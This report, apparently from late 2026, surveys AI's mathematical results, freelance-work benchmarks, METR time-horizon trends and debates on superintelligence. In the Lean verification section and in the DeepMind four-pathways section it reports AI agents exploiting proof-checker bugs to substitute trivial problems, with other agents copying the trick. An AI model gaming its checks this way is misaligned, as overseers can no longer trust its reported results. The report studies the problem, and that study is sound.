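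The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had shown that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs had accepted every step.

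They had reason to use several programs, because during 2026 AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's own (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people feared that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, much as models in training exploit a weak judge. Breitner had not seen any model do this unless someone asked it to. He had just finished a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

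On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it also passed all his checks. Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein is writing an explanation with the help of three AI systems, and his 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

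Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so its proof is strong evidence that AI systems are not capped at human ability. It is weaker evidence that a model can make such discoveries alone. The proof builds on half a century of human work but reaches a result that no human had reached, which shows that a model can depend on human knowledge without being limited by it.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants efficiently. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both companies proved that the number of additions and multiplications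 needed for permanents grows faster than any polynomial, though with different lower bounds. Because two companies' models solved the problem on the same day, it is hard to attribute such results to one lucky run.

### Class groups and the elliptic-curve seeds

Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) reports that a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced Google DeepMind's result of 2 December under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

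The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can split into irreducible factors in more than one way. If we add √−5 to the whole numbers, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each class group occurs. Their rule implies, for example, that the size of the class group is divisible by 3 about 44% of the time in one large family of number systems.

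DeepMind proved one case of the conjecture, and a computer checked the main theorems. People supplied the conjecture, the surrounding theory and expert direction, and the agents searched for the proof. Like the Riemann proof, the result is evidence against the idea that AI is capped at human ability, but it doesn't show that the agents could have found the proof without Pagano.

Widely used American cryptography standards depend on elliptic curves that their designers derived from 160-bit numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some cryptographers suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for it. In 2023, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a reward for finding the phrase.

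In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that an internal Claude model had worked out in under half an hour how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less likely. Valsorda reproduced the result, as he reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

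There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, too many to search. But if a generator starts from a clock that counts seconds, there are only about 315 million possible starting points in a decade, which a computer can try quickly. Each is easy to check, because the right one reproduces the published seeds exactly and a wrong one almost certainly won't. People had supplied the puzzle, the seeds, the software of the period and a mistaken clue.

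This case is the most relevant to the premise about private thoughts. Nobody had published where the seeds came from, and the best-known testimony was wrong, but the model worked out their origin from traces the procedure had left in the numbers. It could not have recovered a thought that left no trace, such as what the person who started the generator was thinking that day. The discovery also didn't require superhuman reasoning, since a programmer who guessed right could have confirmed it.

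### The Remote Labor Index

An AI system can solve famous problems in number theory and still be unable to do most people's jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how much ordinary paid work AI agents can complete, using 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients, including animation, architectural drawing, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

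An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that pass. An agent gets no credit for nearly finished work, so a film with excellent animation but no soundtrack fails.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance would typically shift each of these later scores by about three percentage points, which is too little to explain the rise or Fable's lead.

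GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves, but it completed only about a fifth of these freelance projects. A freelance project has few hidden rules to discover, but it may involve dozens of files and many small decisions about quality, and one poor decision can lead the client to reject the work.

Mazeika and colleagues also classified the failures of the 2025 agents. Nearly half of the rejected deliverables were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Others contained corrupted files or were inconsistent, such as a building whose appearance changed from one view to the next. A person would notice many of these faults on opening the files. The mix of failures has probably changed as agents have improved, but Claude Fable 5.2 still fails on 58.7% of the projects. The index leaves out work that involves talking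 with the client, such as tutoring, so it may overstate how much remote work agents could do.

### Whether success depends on checking

All the discoveries described here have answers that a computer can check or an expert can confirm by calculation, and people chose most of the problems. Aaronson describes the people whose work AI has overtaken as those who cared about "solving crisply-stated problems". Harvey thinks the new systems are far better than any human at the part of mathematical research that consists of solving hard problems.

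A computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is well explained, and experts criticised the October papers mostly for their explanations. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Harvey gave up on reading the multiplication paper, although Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to follow it within minutes. He suggests that the fault may lie with human readers, but a paper still falls short if its intended readers cannot follow it.

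How useful an unreliable system is also depends on how easily people can check its work. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it attempted, but this was enough for major advances in mathematics because OpenAI could set the other attempts aside. An agent that succeeds on 41% of freelance projects has a much higher success rate, but a client must inspect everything it delivers. If inspection takes almost as long as doing the work, the agent saves little time.

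AI systems can improve in a field even when their work can't be checked automatically. For the Remote Labor Index, people judge films and floor plans by looking at them, and the share of projects they accepted from the best agent rose from one in forty to two in five over thirteen months.

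## Positions and forecasts on superhuman general intelligence

People who agree on how AI systems have performed on proofs, games and freelance projects still draw opposite conclusions about superintelligence. They disagree about what today's systems lack and how hard it will be to add.

### The main positions

The most confident forecasters assume that developers can supply whatever is missing by extending present methods. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Ramez Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) on his blog, says he is agnostic about a sudden takeoff but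 expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon. Both forecasts require such extensions to keep working. Training on rewards enabled models to solve Chollet's puzzles, which earlier models had failed, but the next missing ability may be harder to add.

Silver and Sutton think learning from experience is the main thing missing. Their position depends on whether a system can readily get informative rewards from the world, which is easy in chess and hard in medicine. In a 2025 interview, Sutton went further than their joint essay and argued that language models are the wrong starting point, because they have no goal in the world and so no signal of when they are wrong. Supporters of scaling often quote Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, but Sutton counts language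 models among the latter.

LeCun and Chollet want different designs. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, networks that predict what will happen in their surroundings. He thinks it is wasteful to predict every detail, such as the movement of each leaf in a video of a tree. In the design he favours, one network turns the present scene into a summary s and another turns the later scene into a summary s′. A predictor P then tries to make

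‖P(s) − s′‖²

as small as possible. The summaries can leave out the leaves and keep the car that is about to turn. The network could also cheat by giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero, so the training needs an extra rule to prevent this. LeCun's case depends on the claim that systems trained mainly on text cannot acquire an adequate model of the physical world.

Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains a few examples and a neural network guides the search. Language-model systems have since done very well on his tests, which weakens the claim that they cannot adapt to new problems. But some of the best entries write programs and test them against the examples, much as Chollet recommended, so the results can also be seen as partial support for his approach.

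Some researchers who reject language models still expect superintelligence. LeCun has repeatedly said that machines will eventually surpass people in every field, and Silver's company aims to build such a machine. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise abstractions. It proposes writing down similar abstractions for other fields, for example as a network of medical facts and the relations between them, and generating training problems from them. Small models trained on these problems would become superhuman specialists, and a general model would divide each question among them. The paper objects to the energy use and shallow reasoning of giant general models, but it expects a society of specialists to approach the breadth of AGI. Such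 a society would meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence if it succeeded in every field, since the definition allows for a collective.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the speed and extent of AI's effects. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to rearrange their buildings and production lines around it. This argument could be right even if a laboratory built an AGI next year.

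Narayanan and Kapoor also think in their essay that people are already close to the best achievable performance on many real tasks, especially when they work in teams and use ordinary software. If the best teams predicted the winners of 75% of close elections, and chance events made it impossible to exceed 78%, no machine could outperform those teams by more than three percentage points, however intelligent it was. Such a limit is plausible for predicting elections but less so for mathematics, where nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge found one with Claude.

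The strongest sceptical position is that nobody can build general intelligence through statistical learning from human data. Van Rooij and colleagues hold this view, and Landgrebe and Smith go further, arguing that nobody can build it on a computer at all. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument holds only if human behaviour is among the cases that are hard to learn, and Landgrebe and Smith's holds only if nobody can build an intelligent system without first having a mathematical model of one. Neither group has shown that its premise is true.

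### DeepMind's four pathways

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* starts with a machine at the level of the median human, which is as far as many of these disputes go. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could then reach superintelligence. All four could happen at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

The first pathway is scaling, which means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, that investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together these give

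1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. A developer could then run vast numbers of human-level systems, each much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that this was a step beyond AGI, even if no single copy was smarter than a person. For them, the main uncertainty is whether scaling can last long enough.

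Even without better models, falling costs would have large effects. If the cost of running a fixed task falls fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. By then almost anyone could afford a search for proofs as large as those that only leading companies run now. However, competitors would have the same tools, and some work might always require the newest and most expensive models.

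Changing the basic algorithms is another pathway. Genewein and colleagues describe the current recipe as pretraining followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with long reasoning, document retrieval and software tools added when the model is used. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is insufficient for AGI. The missing ingredients they list include much larger working memories, the ability to keep learning after training, and reliable decisions in interactive environments.

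This only partly supports the sceptics, because Genewein and colleagues distinguish between gradually changing the recipe and replacing it. Many researchers are already working on the missing ingredients, and the recipe may develop "relatively smoothly" into one that is sufficient. Reinforcement learning was one such addition. Genewein and colleagues would expect a complete replacement, such as a new kind of network or hardware modelled on neurons, mainly if these additions stopped working, and they consider its timing nearly impossible to predict.

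Superintelligence could also emerge from a group of AGIs, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. AI workers could exchange far more information than people can, and the head of a company of AIs could communicate directly with every employee. It is unclear how much near-identical copies would gain from working together. As in majority voting, copies that make the same mistakes can't correct one another, and human organisations also benefit from members who know different things.

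The last pathway is recursive self-improvement, and Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of it to human evolution. AI systems can improve the code and designs of their successors, which corresponds to genetic change. They can produce proofs, software and other records that later systems learn from, as people do through culture. They can also specialise, which frees resources for further specialisation. Most recent human progress has come from culture and specialisation because people can't easily rewrite their own genes. AI systems could use all three forms of improvement.

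Genewein and colleagues also list seven sources of friction, each with something that might reduce it.

| Friction | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Good data run out. | Simulations, generated data and methods that need fewer examples |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast. | Revenue from AI and more efficient systems |
| Large pretrained networks turn out to be insufficient. | Additions to the recipe, or a new one |
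| Research gets harder as a field matures. | AI systems that do research |
| Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. | Learning through interaction, or large groups of systems |
| Nobody can measure general ability above the human level. | Automatically generated tests and AI assistance for human judges |
| Governments or developers slow AI down on purpose. | Economic and military competition |

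The fifth friction, called the abstraction barrier, is closest to the argument about human data. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors, suggests that models can recombine concepts people have already put into words but cannot derive new ones from raw observation. The report gives the example of a modern model trained on an equally large body of text containing only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity without calculus or the concept of gravitation.

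The thought experiment is persuasive about a model that only reads. But no person in 1600 could have worked out general relativity either, and the people who did had three more centuries of measurements and mathematics. A fairer test would let the model run experiments and build on its own results over many generations. The new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that models can invent useful concepts in mathematics. Physics and biology may be harder, since a model would have to test a new concept against the world, and Genewein and colleagues note that some experiments cannot be sped up.

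Genewein and colleagues describe an existing case of the measurement problem, in a simulated conference where AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents reported the cheating to their peers and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. A training process that relied on that checker would have rewarded the cheating, and fewer people would be able to notice such cheating by systems above the human level.

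### METR's time horizons

To estimate how long all this might take, many forecasters start from a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in time taken by a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A simple way to write such a curve is

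P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take just under seven hours, and 20% of tasks that take 108 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. If a model has a two-hour horizon, its chance of solving a particular two-hour task can still be far from 50%. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

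*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's latest finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Earlier estimates of the pace varied with the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the previous set of tasks, the last two figures had been 165 and 109 days. Both sets show acceleration, but a modest change in the tasks shortened the last two doubling times by about 20%. The January set also had 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, and people had actually been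 timed on only five of them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR bases its human task times only on successful attempts, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

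### A short extrapolation

If horizons start at 27 hours in November 2026 and keep doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon m months later is

H(m) = 27 × 2^(m/3.6) hours

The table compares this with the slower pace METR measured for the whole period since 2019. The last row approximates DeepMind's standard for superintelligence as 10,000 experts each working 2,000 hours a year for ten years.

| Human working time | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 196 days |
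|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | March 2030 |
| 10,000 people for ten years (200 million hours) | 22.8 | 2033 | 2039 |

An error in the starting point has little effect on the dates. If the true horizon today is lower by a factor of 2.3, each date in the faster column becomes about four months later. The extrapolation depends much more on assumptions that no analysis of past results can confirm.

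One assumption is that the causes of the growth will continue. If investment kept growing 2.5-fold a year until 2033, it would rise more than 500-fold. AI companies and their suppliers already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so this would exceed the output of the world economy. Investment growth must therefore slow well before then, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

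The extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so part of the rapid rise since 2023 came from progress through this easier range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports the extrapolation within the range of the tested tasks, but nobody has timed people on anything close to the tasks in the last row.

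Such tasks may not even be comparable. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A project that occupies 10,000 experts for a decade includes both work that can be divided among people and decisions about what to do next, and its total hours do not show which part is hard.

Finally, the tested tasks have to resemble the work that matters. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so METR compares the time people take on them with that of a new employee who lacks a regular employee's background knowledge. It also found that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Epoch AI found that progress has recently accelerated on several measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may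 not have accelerated in the same way in fields where results are harder to check.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and he welcomed the move towards more creative tests. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results are evidence of a lag rather than a fixed limit.

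*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Naam, a futurist and novelist, focused on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. A widely shared extrapolation, which converts scores on a combined index of benchmarks into time horizons, gave the best models 26.7 hours on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

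Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the requests at every length were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a quarter were impossible, it could never reach 80%. The comparison also uses an extrapolated horizon rather than one METR measured, and it leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similar data. Even if these problems account for most of the gap, the extrapolation greatly overstates how much routine work a company can hand over without checking it.

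### AI systems that do AI research

Extrapolations of past progress could also underestimate future progress, because AI may speed up its own development. If AI systems found an algorithm that learned from nearly as few examples as people do, a shortage of human-written text would no longer limit their successors much. The systems would need to be good at AI research to find it, but not generally intelligent.

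Current models are well suited to some of this research. A program can train a small network on a fixed amount of text, measure its loss on new text and compare the result with the previous best. This gives reinforcement learning and automated search a clear score to improve. However, some algorithms work well only in large models, where each test takes a lot of compute. A lower loss also does not guarantee that a system is better at learning unfamiliar subjects.

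METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on easily measured research. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one task with a clear target, and choosing a promising research direction is closer to the test-design task on which models failed.

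METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined research across a whole company. Mowshowitz summarises its main estimate as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI assistance probably caused most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

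In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research completely. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For progress to accelerate without more computing power, better AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better AI.

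A simplified model shows what this requires. Suppose an improvement of size g leads, through this loop, to a further improvement of size rg, which leads to another of size r²g, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

g + rg + r²g + … = g/(1 − r)

With r = 0.2, an initial gain of 10% levels off at a total of 12.5%. With r = 1, each round of improvement is as large as the last, and with r above 1, each round is larger than the last.

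In his September essay, Naam estimates that the real loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts r between 0.1 and 0.2 in this simplified model. He expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, but he doesn't expect a sudden jump to superintelligence. His reasons include the gap between benchmarks and real research, the rapidly growing resources needed to maintain the present pace, and the fact that ideas tend to become harder to find. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

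Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they argue that AI could change the economics of research. Training a human researcher takes years, whereas if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. The AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments, and part of the assumed growth in compute comes from investment that may not continue.

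Davidson thinks the shortage of computers for experiments could still become the bottleneck. Suppose researchers spend a share w of a project waiting for experiments, and AI makes the rest of the work k times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If waiting takes up 30% of a project's time and AI does the rest 3.5 times as fast, the project goes twice as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. A twofold speed-up is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic views, in which waiting already takes up most of the time, but it is compatible with a limit not far above the present rate. AI could raise this limit by choosing better experiments, which again requires judgement.

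METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared after Naam's September essay and weakens his claim that acceleration is absent. But it does not show that the loop sustains itself, because a single doubling of speed could come from a weak loop or from the one-time benefit of a new training method. Davidson similarly says that some of the recent gains came from unusually productive reinforcement learning. Repeated measurements over several generations of models would distinguish these explanations much better than one comparison.

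Even if r stays well below 1 and there is no runaway loop, many AIs doing research could still find an algorithm that learns from fewer examples, just as human researchers found the transformer. Naam's objections make a sudden explosion less likely, but they don't show that AI will always need as much data as it does today.

### Surveys and forecasts

In a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Sceptics often cite this result, but the question was about a method, not about when AGI will arrive. The majority view is open both to LeCun, who wants to replace language models, and to someone at DeepMind who expects a few additions to be enough. The meaning of "current approaches"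 has also changed, since reasoning models were only about six months old when the report came out.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. They asked other participants when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and that combined forecast gave the same chance by 2116.

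An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should be close together, yet they differ by 69 years. The researchers evidently had no settled forecast. Expertise in building AI systems is also different from skill at forecasting, and people who expect dramatic progress may be more willing to answer such a survey. The shift towards earlier dates between surveys is probably more informative than either date. Both surveys predate most of AI's progress in reasoning and research mathematics.

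In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of more than 300 experts. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked participants what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that reality had most closely matched each scenario. The average answer was 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one.

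Short-range forecasts are quick to check. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the best measured time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had been too cautious. By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.
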